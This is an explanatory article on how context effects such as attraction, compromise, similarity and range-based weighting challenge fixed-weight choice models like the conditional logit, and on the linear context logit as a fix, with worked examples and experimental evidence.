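# Learning human preferences from choices when the options on offer change the weights on features

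## Predicting choices from features with fixed weights

Preference learning means inferring what people want from the choices they make. Economists use it to forecast demand, online shops use it to decide what to recommend, and AI developers use it to train systems on human judgements. Much of this work makes the simplifying assumption that each property of an option, such as its price, counts for the same amount whatever else is on offer. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have repeatedly found people choosing in ways that this assumption rules out.

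*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) shows the problem in a small experiment with televisions. Sixty people chose between a $503 television with picture quality rated 8.0 out of 10 and a $350 television rated 5.5. Two thirds chose the $503 television, which means they were willing to pay about $61 for each extra point of quality. Another sixty people, assigned at random, were offered the same two televisions plus a third, priced at $339 and rated 3.5. Only one of them chose the third television, but 57% chose the $350 one, compared with 33% in the first group.

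Judging by its choices, the first group seems to care a good deal about picture quality, while the second seems keener on saving money. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, a real difference in taste is an unlikely explanation. A system that learns preferences has only the choices to learn from, and if it mistakes the menu's effect for the person's taste, its recommendations will go wrong when the menu changes.

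### The conditional logit

A choice set C is the set of options from which a person picks one. A feature is a measured property of an option, such as price, and the features of option i form a vector x_i. An option's utility is the value the person places on it, and a feature's weight is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to that utility. If the vector θ contains the weights, the utility of option i is θ·x_i, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight.

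If people simply took the option with the highest utility, they would order the same dish every time they saw the same menu. They don't, as Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, point out. Random utility models deal with this by adding a random amount to each option's utility before the person picks the largest total. The noise might stand for imperfect access to one's own wants, or for wants that really do fluctuate. The usual choice of noise is an independent draw for each option from the standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−z)). Its attraction is largely mathematical, because it gives the choice probabilities a simple form:

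Pr(i from C) = exp(θ·x_i) / (sum over j in C of exp(θ·x_j))

This is the conditional logit. The exponentials make every utility positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The model has fixed weights because the same θ applies in every choice set. The noise also sets the scale of the weights, so doubling all of them makes choices more predictable but leaves the trade-off between price and quality unchanged.

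With two options the formula shrinks to

Pr(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·(x_i − x_j)))

so that only the differences between the two options' features matter. This is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual starting point for reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score an AI system's answers.

If a person choosing among the three televisions has weights of −1 for each $100 of price and 0.8 for each point of quality, the $503 television has utility −5.03 + 6.4 = 1.37. The table gives the remaining values, first with all three televisions on offer and then without the $339 one.

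| Television | Quality | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability, three on offer | Probability, two on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $503 | 8.0 | 1.37 | 3.94 | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| $350 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| $339 | 3.5 | −0.59 | 0.55 | 8.0% | – |

The odds of choosing the $503 television over the $350 one are 1.6 to 1 whether or not the cheapest television is on offer. When it is removed, its 8% share goes to the other two in proportion to their existing shares.

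The standard way to estimate the weights is maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of weights is the product of the probabilities those weights give to the choices people actually made, and the best estimate is the set with the highest likelihood. In the first group of television buyers, 40 chose the more expensive option and 20 the cheaper one, so the likelihood is p^40 × (1 − p)^20, where p is the probability of choosing the more expensive one. It is highest at p = 2/3. Many pairs of weights produce that p, so estimating both weights requires data on more than one pair of televisions, including options that differ in other ways. In the conditional logit, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so a computer can find the best fit reliably.

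Reliable computation does not help if the model has the wrong form. A conditional logit fitted to both groups of buyers at once puts the odds of choosing the $503 television over the $350 one at 65 to 54, the pooled count. The actual odds were 40 to 20 in the first group and 25 to 34 in the second, so the estimate matches neither. Matching each group requires different weights. If the price weight is fixed at −1 per $100, the quality weight has to be 0.89 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. One could equally fix the quality weight and vary the price weight. Some later models, such as the linear context logit, let the weights depend on the average features of the choice set.

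### What adding an option may do

The constant odds in the table are an instance of a general rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. For any two choice sets C and C′ that both contain options i and j,

Pr(i from C) / Pr(j from C) = Pr(i from C′) / Pr(j from C′)

The conditional logit obeys IIA because the choice probabilities of i and j have the same denominator. It cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, leaving exp(θ·(x_i − x_j)), which doesn't depend on any third option. The logit is also the only random utility model that satisfies IIA, as Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) note in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*.

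IIA is a strong assumption that lets an analyst predict many choices from little data. In an example from Seshadri and colleagues, a person picks a, b and c from a set of three with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, these probabilities determine the probabilities for every pair. The person would pick a over b eight times in nine, and would be equally likely to pick b or c. Without IIA, the three numbers don't constrain the pairwise probabilities at all. An analyst who relies on IIA where it fails can therefore be badly wrong about menus that nobody has tried yet.

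Regularity is a weaker rule. If a smaller choice set A lies inside a larger one B, then for every option x in A,

Pr(x from A) ≥ Pr(x from B)

Regularity means that adding options never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Anything that obeys IIA also obeys regularity, because IIA fixes the ratio between any two shares, so a new option scales all the old shares down by the same factor. The reverse does not hold, because regularity only limits each share on its own. For example, a new option might take 20 percentage points from one option and 2 from another, which changes the odds between them without raising either share.

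In a random utility model whose utilities stay the same from one choice set to the next, a new option can't make an old one more likely to be chosen, whatever the shape of the noise. The same is true of a population of people with different tastes. Simonson and Tversky (1992) observe in *Choice in Context* that regularity holds across a population if each member always picks the option they value most, although the relative shares of two options may still change. A change in relative shares across a population is therefore weaker evidence about any one person's weights than a rise in an old option's share. In the opening example, the $350 television's share rose both in absolute terms and relative to another option.

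### Attraction, compromise and similarity

A context effect occurs when the rest of the choice set changes a person's relative preference between two options. Psychologists have studied three kinds far more than any others.

The television example is an attraction effect, or very nearly one. A cleaner example starts with two six-packs of beer, one costing $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and the other costing $2.60 with a rating of 70. A third is then added at $3.00, also rated 70. The $2.60 beer dominates the third because it is cheaper and just as good, but the $1.80 beer does not, because its quality is lower. The third beer is a decoy. Hardly anyone buys it, but adding it raises the $2.60 beer's share relative to the $1.80 beer's, which violates IIA. If the $2.60 beer's share of all purchases also rises, regularity fails as well.

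In the compromise effect, the added option is extreme rather than bad. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, illustrate it with two cars, one at $25,000 that does 35 miles per gallon and one at $20,000 that does 30. Adding a $30,000 car that does 40 makes the first car the middle option, and it tends to gain on the second. Adding a $15,000 car that does 25 instead makes the second car the middle option, and it tends to gain on the first. This breaks IIA, but whether it breaks regularity is less certain, because the new car also takes some buyers from the middle car.

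Simonson made that argument in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), which introduced the effect and tested it on 372 students. 51% of students chose a $350 television and 23% chose a $299 one when the third option cost $503. When the third option cost $146, 43% chose the $350 television and 48% chose the $299 one. Across five product types, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle one. Most of these comparisons were between two sets of three options, so they test IIA more directly than regularity.

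Vote splitting is a familiar example of the similarity effect. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing candidate would each get half the votes, and then a second left-wing candidate with much the same programme joins the race. The two left-wing candidates might get a quarter each, while the right-wing candidate keeps half. The odds between the original candidates have then shifted from even to two to one in favour of the right-wing candidate, which violates IIA. Regularity still holds, because neither original candidate's share has risen. A conditional logit that gave all three candidates equal utility would predict a third of the vote for each.

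Adding a new option makes people choose a similar existing option less often if the two are about equally good (the similarity effect), but may make them choose the existing option more often if the new one is clearly worse (the attraction effect).

### How well the effects hold up

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) first demonstrated the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and televisions, with each option described by two numbers. Different groups saw decoys in different positions. In comparisons between groups, the option that dominated the decoy gained 9.2 percentage points on average, and its share rose in 18 of 24 cases. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Among these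 students, the dominating option's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it, a much smaller difference, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers. Even a modest violation of regularity was notable, because earlier tests had not found one.

Later work confirmed the effect under similar conditions. In Simonson's study, the share of people choosing a $1.90 beer rose from 31% to 43% when he added a beer that it dominated. Simonson and Tversky used richer materials, including catalogue pictures of microwave ovens. The share choosing one Panasonic oven rose from 43% to 60% when they added a larger Panasonic with a much smaller discount. With sixty people in each group, this increase was only just significant on a one-tailed test.

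The attraction effect appeared less often when researchers moved further from tables of numbers. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. They found a significant effect in four of the five that presented every feature purely as a number, and in two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers. The effect never appeared in the 27 studies where people could see, touch or taste at least one feature. One comparison changed only how a gamble's chance of winning was presented. A decoy raised the target gamble's share from 21% to 37% when the chance was given as a percentage, but only from 34% to 35% when it was shown as the shaded part of a wheel.

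Even for the televisions, the result changed when photographs replaced the quality ratings. With photographs, adding the decoy reduced the $350 television's share of choices from 53% to 35%, the reverse of an attraction effect. In a repeat with 4,033 web users, the decoy had no effect when quality was shown in photographs but still helped its target when quality was given as numbers. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce two of the studies by Simonson and Tversky.

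Describing options with numbers doesn't guarantee the attraction effect either. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect and got 11 reliable ones, fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Layout also matters a great deal. According to a review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, tables with one option per row produce attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When the same tables have one option per column, the similarity effect appears, the compromise effect reverses and the attraction effect mostly disappears. Tight deadlines also weaken the attraction and compromise effects.

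The effect looks small outside the laboratory. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain and found that dominated wines shifted preferences between popular pairs by roughly 1%. Frequent wine buyers showed little or no effect. The choice sets are approximate because the researchers inferred what was on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. They also cite a large field experiment on a flight-booking site that found no attraction effect.

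Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Suppose a person chooses the target 30 times and its competitor 20 times in one choice set, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times in another. Pooling the counts gives the target 53%, which looks like a small context effect. Averaging the two sets' shares, 60% and 40%, gives 50%, which means no effect. Katsimpokis and colleagues show that the pooled measure, which many studies have used, can err in either direction. When they reanalysed five published studies with better measures, the conclusion changed in at least a quarter of the cases.

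The broader evidence on relative shares is still fairly solid. Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that all three effects robustly changed the share of one option relative to another. Attraction and compromise had only a weak effect on absolute shares. An older meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee (1995), *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys violated IIA throughout, but violated regularity only when they favoured the higher-quality brand. Changes in relative shares are enough to contradict a conditional logit with one set of weights for everyone, because it predicts that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. The case against stable utilities in general depends more on increases in absolute shares, for which the evidence is much weaker.

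## Why the other options change what people weigh

If no single set of weights fits the choices people make from different menus, the obvious repair is to let the weights change with the menu. Tomlinson and Benson put this in its most general form by replacing θ with θ + F(C), where F is any function of the choice set:

Pr(i from C) = exp([θ + F(C)]·x_i) / (sum over j in C of exp([θ + F(C)]·x_j))

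A feature context effect occurs when F(C) is not zero and F differs between choice sets, so that features of the choice set change the weight on some feature. Adding the same vector to the weights for every choice set would only produce another fixed-weight model.

One example is a diner who cares about price, speed of service and wine, with base weights of −1, 1 and 1. Between two fast-food places, speed matters more and wine less, so the weights become −1, 2 and 0. Between two expensive restaurants, they become −1, 0 and 2. Between one cheap and one expensive restaurant, F(C) is zero, so the base weights apply.

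F is too flexible to be useful on its own. In the opening example, the second group of buyers chose among three televisions, and weights of −3.39 for each $100 and 1.95 for each point of quality exactly reproduce the share who chose each one. If the buyers had split differently, another pair of weights would have fitted just as well. A model that can match any result from this menu can't predict choices from the next one unless F is restricted. Psychologists and economists have proposed several restrictions, but they disagree even about the sign of the effect.

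### Trade-offs people bring with them

Seshadri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on an item. People were more willing when the item cost about $10 than when it cost $120. The drive and the saving were the same in both cases, so fixed weights on time and money can't explain the difference.

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that an option's value has two parts, roughly

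V(x) = (sum over features k of w_k(B)·v_k(x_k)) + R(x, C)

Here v_k(x_k) is the value of option x's level of feature k. The weight w_k(B) depends on the background B, which includes choices the person has faced before. R(x, C) measures how well x compares with each other option now on offer.

The background section of *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose between two computers, one of which had more memory at an extra cost of $2.50 per kilobyte. People who had just made a choice in which extra memory cost $0.22 per kilobyte tended to pick the cheaper computer. Those who had just seen a price of $17.50 per kilobyte tended to pay for the memory. The two computers were the same for everyone, so a record of the final menu alone would not show why their choices differed.

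Only the w_k(B) term changes the weights. R adds value to an option for its advantages over particular rivals, which is how the model accounts for attraction and compromise effects. The model can't account for the similarity effect, as Noguchi and Stewart point out, and it gives each option a value but no probability of being chosen. Seshadri and colleagues also object that the analyst has to invent the function that turns context into weights, because Tversky and Simonson gave no procedure for learning it from choices.

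### Features that stand out

Salience theory specifies how the weights depend on the options. A feature is salient when an option's value on it stands out from the average in the choice set, and people give salient features too much weight. *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) illustrates this with two wines. In a shop, a French syrah costs $20 and an Australian shiraz $10. The buyer thinks the syrah is 50% better, but it costs twice as much, so the buyer takes the shiraz. A restaurant sells the same wines for $60 and $50. The syrah now costs only 20% more, so the same buyer orders the syrah.

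For an option's level a of some feature and the average level ā, the theory makes two main assumptions about the salience function σ(a, ā). Ordering means that salience rises as a and ā move further apart. Diminishing sensitivity means that salience falls when both rise by the same amount. One function that satisfies both is

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

Without any distortion, a buyer values an option of quality q and price p, both measured in dollars, at q − p. A buyer swayed by salience values it at

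- (2q − 2δp) / (1 + δ) if its quality is more salient than its price
- (2δq − 2p) / (1 + δ) if its price is more salient than its quality

The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 there is no distortion, and as δ approaches 0 the buyer considers only the salient feature.

Suppose the syrah is worth $30 to the buyer and the shiraz $20. Without distortion, the buyer would be indifferent between them in both places, since the extra $10 of quality costs an extra $10. In the shop, the salience of the syrah's price is 5/35, or 0.14, and the salience of its quality is 5/55, or 0.09. Price is also the more salient feature of the shiraz, so the buyer chooses the shiraz, which is cheaper, for any δ below 1. In the restaurant, the salience of the syrah's price falls to 5/115, or 0.04, while the salience of its quality stays at 0.09. Quality is now the more salient feature of both wines, so the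 buyer chooses the syrah. The conditional logit predicts no change, because the markup leaves the differences between the wines unchanged.

Salience theory also predicts that poor-value decoys help high-quality options but not low-quality ones. That agrees fairly well with Heath and Chatterjee's meta-analysis, in which decoys violated regularity only when they favoured the higher-quality brand.

### Features with a wide range

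Two other theories replace the average with the range, the gap between the best and worst values of a feature in the choice set. In Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's theory of focusing (2013), people attend most to the features on which the options differ most, so a wider range raises a feature's weight. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, assume instead that a wider range lowers the weight. For example, a $5,000 difference in salary looks large when the jobs on offer pay between $108,000 and $113,000, and much smaller when they pay between $68,000 and $153,000.

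Apart from the sign, the mathematics is the same:

U(x | C) = sum over features k of w(Δ_k)·u_k(x_k)

where u_k(x_k) is the utility that option x's level of feature k would have without distortion, and Δ_k is the largest value of u_k in the choice set minus the smallest. If u_k is simply θ_k times the feature, the weight on the feature becomes θ_k·w(Δ_k). In the general notation, the entry of F(C) for feature k is θ_k·(w(Δ_k) − 1). The theories measure range in utility rather than in dollars or minutes, so an analyst needs some idea of a person's preferences before calculating the ranges that are supposed to distort them.

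Focusing assumes that w increases with the range, while relative thinking assumes that w decreases, but slowly enough that w(Δ)·Δ still increases. So a $600 gap in a menu with a $600 range still feels bigger than a $50 gap in a menu with a $50 range. Bushong and colleagues sometimes add a more tentative assumption, that w stays between two positive limits, so that a real difference always keeps some weight, however wide the range.

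Under these assumptions, when there are only two options and two features, the range on each feature is the difference between the options. Because w(Δ)·Δ increases with Δ in both theories, the option with the larger advantage is still preferred, and distortion can change only the strength of that preference.

With more features, even a choice between two options can go wrong, because focusing favours an option with one big advantage and relative thinking favours one with several small advantages. Suppose Los Angeles beats Chicago by 4 units of utility on weather and loses by 1.5 units on each of three other features. Chicago is better overall, by 4.5 to 4. If the weight w on each feature is the square root of its range, the weather counts for 8 and the other three features together for about 5.5, so a focuser moves to Los Angeles. If Chicago's three advantages are instead 1.3 units each,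 Los Angeles is better overall, by 4 to 3.9. But if w is one divided by the square root of the range, the weather counts for 2 and the other three features together for about 3.4, so a relative thinker moves to Chicago.

### One decoy, three predictions

The theories make different predictions in a small example. A better phone has a quality value of 10 and a price value of −5, and a cheaper phone has values of 6 and −2. Without distortion, the better phone has the higher total value, 5 to 4. The shop then adds a third phone with values of 10 and −10. It has the same quality as the better phone but costs more, so nobody should want it. Adding it leaves the range of quality at 4 but widens the range of price from 3 to 8.

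For a focuser with w = √Δ, the better phone's lead over the cheaper one is 4 × 2 − 3 × 1.73 = 2.80 without the third phone. Adding the third phone raises the price weight to 2.83, so the lead becomes 8 − 8.49 = −0.49 and the focuser prefers the cheaper phone. The preference flips only when the third phone's price value is below about −9.1.

For a relative thinker with w = 1/√Δ, the lead is initially 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.58 = 0.27. Adding the third phone lowers the price weight to 0.35, which raises the lead to 0.94. (This w breaks the tentative assumption about limits, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The table also shows the predictions of fixed weights and of salience theory with δ = 0.5.

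| Theory | Better phone's lead, two phones | Better phone's lead, three phones |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Focusing, w = √Δ | 2.80 | −0.49 |
| Relative thinking, w = 1/√Δ | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Salience, δ = 0.5 | −1.33 | 8.67 |

The rules use different scales, so only the signs and the changes along each row are meaningful. Under salience, adding the third phone flips the choice in the opposite direction from focusing. With two phones, price is the more salient feature of both, and the cheaper one wins. The third phone raises the average price to 5.67, close to the better phone's price of 5, so the better phone's quality now stands out instead of its price. The cheaper phone's price still stands out.

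In that last menu, quality gets extra weight for one phone while price gets extra weight for the other. A single vector θ + F(C) can't represent this, because it applies the same weights to every option in the choice set. Salience theory needs an F that depends on the option as well as the choice set. The range theories fit the general form.

The third phone is a decoy that can produce an attraction effect, since the better phone dominates it and the cheaper one doesn't. Relative thinking and salience both predict this effect, while focusing predicts the reverse. The attraction effects found with two numerical features are therefore evidence against focusing in that setting. They support relative thinking less strongly than they seem to. Bushong and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies in which the effect did not grow as the decoy stretched the range further, which is hard to reconcile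 with a theory about ranges. In response, they cite the meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee, which suggests that range does matter.

### Experiments that stretch the range

Some of the oldest evidence comes from ratings. In an experiment that Noguchi and Stewart describe, people rated apartments by rent and commuting time. The difference in attractiveness between a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute was smaller when the commutes ranged from 1 to 50 minutes than when they ranged from 10 to 26. Relative thinking predicts this, but Noguchi and Stewart get the same result from a model in which people count how often one value beats others they have in mind, so the experiment doesn't prove that weights change.

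Bushong and colleagues tested choices more directly. They asked people to imagine spending 30 minutes in a shop to buy a phone that turned out to cost $500, and then asked whether they would fill in a 15-minute survey to save $5. One group had expected a price of $490 to $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes, while the other had expected $190 to $810 and 15 to 45 minutes. As relative thinking predicts, the group with the narrow price range was more willing to do the survey. In a second experiment, with real work and pay, the share of people preferring the job with less work and less pay was 10.8 percentage points higher when the range of pay was wide than when the range of work was wide. Among those who ranked the obviously best and worst jobs correctly, the difference was 14.4 points.

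In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in the laboratory to distinguish focusing from relative thinking. When price increases widened the range of prices on offer, people bought more, which again favours relative thinking. According to the fitted model, adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more.

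The evidence for focusing is just as direct. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2021) offered people streams of payments and treated each payment date as a feature. People became more likely to choose a stream when added options widened the range of payments on the date where that stream had its advantage. The effect weakened when the experimenters showed payments as numbers instead of graphs, and when they made people wait before answering. In another study in the review, Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2022) asked people to take on overtime spread over many days in exchange for a bonus paid all at once. Concentrating the bonus made them willing to work 22.4% more than ordinary discounting of the future could explain.

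To reconcile the two theories, Bushong and colleagues suggested that focusing might determine which features people attend to, while relative thinking might determine how they judge differences on those features. Relative thinking might then dominate when options have two features, because people can consider both, and focusing might dominate when options have many, because people have to leave some out.

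Bondi and colleagues tested this with 1,603 people recruited online, who each ranked four work contracts. Two of the contracts were always the same. One paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images, and the other paid £2.70 for 12 images. The remaining two were an obviously good and an obviously bad contract, which stretched the range of either pay or work:

| Contract | Wide range of pay | Wide range of work |
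|---|---|---|
| Obviously good | £4.80 for 9 images | £2.70 for 1 image |
| Less work | £2.20 for 9 images | £2.20 for 9 images |
| More pay | £2.70 for 12 images | £2.70 for 12 images |
| Obviously bad | £0.10 for 12 images | £2.20 for 20 images |

Average pay is £2.45 and average work is 10.5 images in both menus. Salience theory and models whose weights follow the averages, such as the linear context logit, therefore predict no difference between the menus. Focusing predicts that the £2.70 contract does better when the range of pay is wide, and relative thinking predicts that it does worse. To make the choice more complex, the researchers gave other participants the same contracts with two more tasks, translating numbers into letters and waiting at the screen. To make people take the ranking seriously, the researchers gave each participant a one in ten chance of having to carry out one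 of the contracts.

With two features, 47.3% preferred the £2.20 contract when the range of pay was wide and 48.1% when the range of work was wide. The 0.9-point difference is well within chance. With four features, the shares were 30.5% and 43.4%, a 12.9-point difference in the direction of focusing. With two features and a 50p bonus for finishing within 30 seconds, the shares were 49.6% and 59.1%, again in the direction of focusing, although the evidence that time pressure itself made the difference is weaker (p = 0.08).

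The results supported half of the proposed reconciliation. Focusing appeared as choices became more complex, but relative thinking did not appear in the simple ones, even though the two-feature design closely followed the one in which Bushong and colleagues had found it. Bushong and colleagues' participants answered faster, with a median time of 19 seconds against 35, but speed doesn't explain the difference, since time pressure pushed people towards focusing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the amount of work at stake or the mix of people in the sample might matter, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

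The null result is also compatible with some people's weights having changed. Each person saw only one menu, so the comparison measures the share of people who would switch in the relative-thinking direction minus the share who would switch in the focusing direction. If the two shares were equal, the difference would be zero. For the same reason, the 12.9-point difference in the four-feature condition is a minimum for the share of people who focus.

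The effects of time and presentation fit together better than those of the number of features. Hurrying people produced focusing in one study, and making them wait weakened it in another. Tight deadlines also weaken the attraction effect, as we would expect if haste moves people away from relative thinking. Showing numbers instead of graphs weakened focusing, whereas Frederick and colleagues found attraction effects mostly when people saw numbers. These studies used quite different tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive.

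The range people respond to may also include options they can no longer choose. In an experiment reported in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012), people saw three lotteries, one of which then disappeared. If the missing lottery had offered the same chance of winning as the riskier remaining lottery but a larger prize, people chose the safer one more often. Soltani and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of prizes, much as relative thinking would. In a later review, *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) attribute it to memory, because people remember the larger prize and the riskier lottery's prize no longer stands out. Under either explanation, F would have to account for more than the current choice set.

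### Choosing the direction in advance

An analyst who builds one of these theories into a model of preferences must assume which way context shifts the weights, and a wrong assumption can be worse than ignoring context. Suppose a person really gives quality and price equal weight but is a relative thinker with w = 1/√Δ. When choosing among the three phones, this person acts as if price mattered 0.71 times as much as quality. Fitting a fixed-weight model to such choices would give an estimate of 0.71, which is too low. An analyst who assumed focusing with w = √Δ would conclude that the wide range of prices had inflated the price weight by a factor of 1.41. Correcting for that would reduce the estimate to 0.50, even further from the true value of 1.

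Estimating from choices whether a wider range raises or lowers a feature's weight is safer, but the estimate may not carry over to other menus. Bondi and colleagues point out that no rule can explain their data if it says weight always rises or always falls with range, regardless of the number of features. A shop that learned its customers' weights from listings showing only price and rating could find that widening the price range has a different effect once it adds delivery time and warranty.

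## The linear context logit: weights that follow the average option

An analyst who wants to learn from choices which way a menu shifts the weights needs a form for F(C) that doesn't fix the signs of the shifts in advance and has few enough parameters to estimate. Tomlinson and Benson derive such a form from three assumptions.

Tomlinson and Benson first assume that each option on the menu makes its own contribution f(x_j) to the shift in weights, and that these contributions add up. This excludes cases in which one option's effect depends on which other options are present. Seshadri and colleagues make the same assumption in a model where particular options, rather than features, influence one another. Tomlinson and Benson's reasons are mostly practical. The number of possible joint effects grows exponentially with menu size, and ordinary datasets contain too few different menus to detect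 them. They also think that few such effects probably exist.

The second assumption is that each option matters less on a longer menu. Dividing the total by the number of options, |C|, gives

F(C) = (1/|C|) · (sum over j in C of f(x_j))

so listing every option twice would leave the weights as they were.

Finally, they assume that f is linear, which means that f(x_j) = A x_j for some matrix A with one row and one column per feature. The average of A x_j over the menu is A times the average option, so

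F(C) = A x_C

where x_C is the average feature vector of the choice set. Adding this to θ gives the linear context logit, or LCL:

Pr(i from C) = exp([θ + A x_C]·x_i) / (sum over j in C of exp([θ + A x_C]·x_j))

With d features, θ contains d base weights and the context matrix A contains d² entries, so the model has d² + d parameters. That is 6 for two features, 30 for five and 756 for 27. The entry A_pq, in row p and column q, is the amount by which the weight on feature p changes when the menu's average of feature q rises by one unit. People dislike high prices, so the weight on price is negative. A positive entry in the price row makes that weight less negative as the average of the column's feature rises, so people mind a high price less. If every entry of A is zero, the LCL is the conditional logit.

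The LCL resembles Tversky and Simonson's model, but it uses the average of the current menu as the background and omits the term that compares each option with its rivals. Unlike their model, it lets an analyst estimate the weights from ordinary records of choices.

The diagonal entries, which link a feature's average to that feature's weight, correspond loosely to context effects. Adding the $3.00 decoy to the two beers raises the average price from $2.20 to $2.47 and the average quality from 60 to 63.3. If the diagonal entries are positive, people mind price less and value quality more, so the $2.60 beer becomes more popular relative to the $1.80 one, as in the attraction effect. Tomlinson and Benson connect negative diagonal entries with the similarity effect, because options that are alike on a feature then make that feature count for less.

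The compromise effect is harder to reproduce. The three cars at $20,000, $25,000 and $30,000 are evenly spaced in both price and mileage. Whatever A is, all three get the same weights, so the middle car's utility is halfway between the other two. The middle car can therefore gain on one of its neighbours when the menu changes, but it can never take more than a third of the choices. Tomlinson and Benson leave for future work the effects that depend on how several options relate to one another.

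### Four restaurants

The diner with base weights of −1 on price, 1 on speed and 1 on wine chooses among these restaurants, with each feature measured from an average of zero:

| Restaurant | Price | Speed | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Quick Taco | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 |

Only two entries of the context matrix are not zero. The effect of average price on the weight of speed is −1, and its effect on the weight of wine is 1. In matrix form,

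A = [0, 0, 0; −1, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0]

with semicolons between the rows. When the menu consists of Burger Express and Quick Taco, the average price is −1. The weight on speed becomes 1 + (−1)(−1) = 2, and the weight on wine becomes 1 + (1)(−1) = 0. The table shows the same calculation for the other two menus, along with the choices that follow.

| Menu | Average price, speed, wine | Weights on price, speed, wine | Favourite under base weights | Favourite under the LCL |
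|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express, Quick Taco | −1, 1.5, −1.5 | −1, 2, 0 | Burger Express, 88% | Burger Express, 88% |
| Burger Express, Steak Deluxe | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 1 | Burger Express, 88% | Burger Express, 88% |
| Steak Deluxe, Château Caviar | 1, −1.5, 1.5 | −1, 0, 2 | Steak Deluxe, 88% | Château Caviar, 88% |

In the first menu, the weights change a lot but the choices don't, because Burger Express beats Quick Taco by one point each on speed and wine, and the two weights add up to 2 either way. In the third menu, the same kind of shift reverses the diner's preference, because Château Caviar is much slower than Steak Deluxe but has better wine.

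Adding Burger Express to the third menu lowers the average price to 1/3, so the weights become −1, 2/3 and 4/3. The utilities are then 1 for Burger Express, 1/3 for Steak Deluxe and −1/3 for Château Caviar, which gives shares of 56%, 29% and 15%. Adding an option has raised Steak Deluxe's share from 12% to 29%, which violates regularity as well as IIA.

An analyst who saw choices from only the three menus in the table could not tell that price caused the shift in weights. Average wine quality rises with average price in these menus, so a matrix that attributes the whole shift to wine quality fits equally well. Identifying A requires more varied menus.

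### Fitting the model

Fitting the LCL means minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum over all observed choices of

−[θ + A x_C]·x_i + log(sum over j in C of exp([θ + A x_C]·x_j))

where i is the option the person chose. Written out, the utility of option i is

(sum over p of θ_p·x_ip) + (sum over p and q of A_pq·x_ip·x_Cq)

This makes the LCL a conditional logit with d² extra features, each the product of one of the option's features and one feature's average over the menu. The features and averages are data, so the utility is linear in the unknown parameters.

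This makes the negative log-likelihood convex. Its first part is linear in θ and A, and its second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is always convex. Both parts are convex, so their sum is too. As with the conditional logit, a method that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get trapped in a poor solution. Different starting guesses will lead to equally good fits, but to the same weights only if the menus vary enough.

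In practice, an optimizer may stop before it reaches the minimum. Tomlinson and Benson ran a standard gradient method called Adam for 500 passes through the data or one hour, whichever came first. On data they simulated from a conditional logit, the LCL's negative log-likelihood was 210,486, slightly worse than the conditional logit's 210,473. The LCL's minimum can't be higher than the conditional logit's, because setting A to zero gives the conditional logit.

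With many features, A has too many entries to interpret easily. L1 regularization reduces the number of nonzero entries by adding λ times the sum of their absolute values to the quantity being minimised. An entry then stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero improves the fit by more than λ per unit. As λ increases, more entries drop to zero, and those that contribute most to the fit last longest. If the fit suddenly worsens when a particular entry drops out, that entry was probably important. On the simulated data without context effects, even the smallest penalty reduced the whole matrix to zero, and the fit did not get worse.

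### A separate line for each influence

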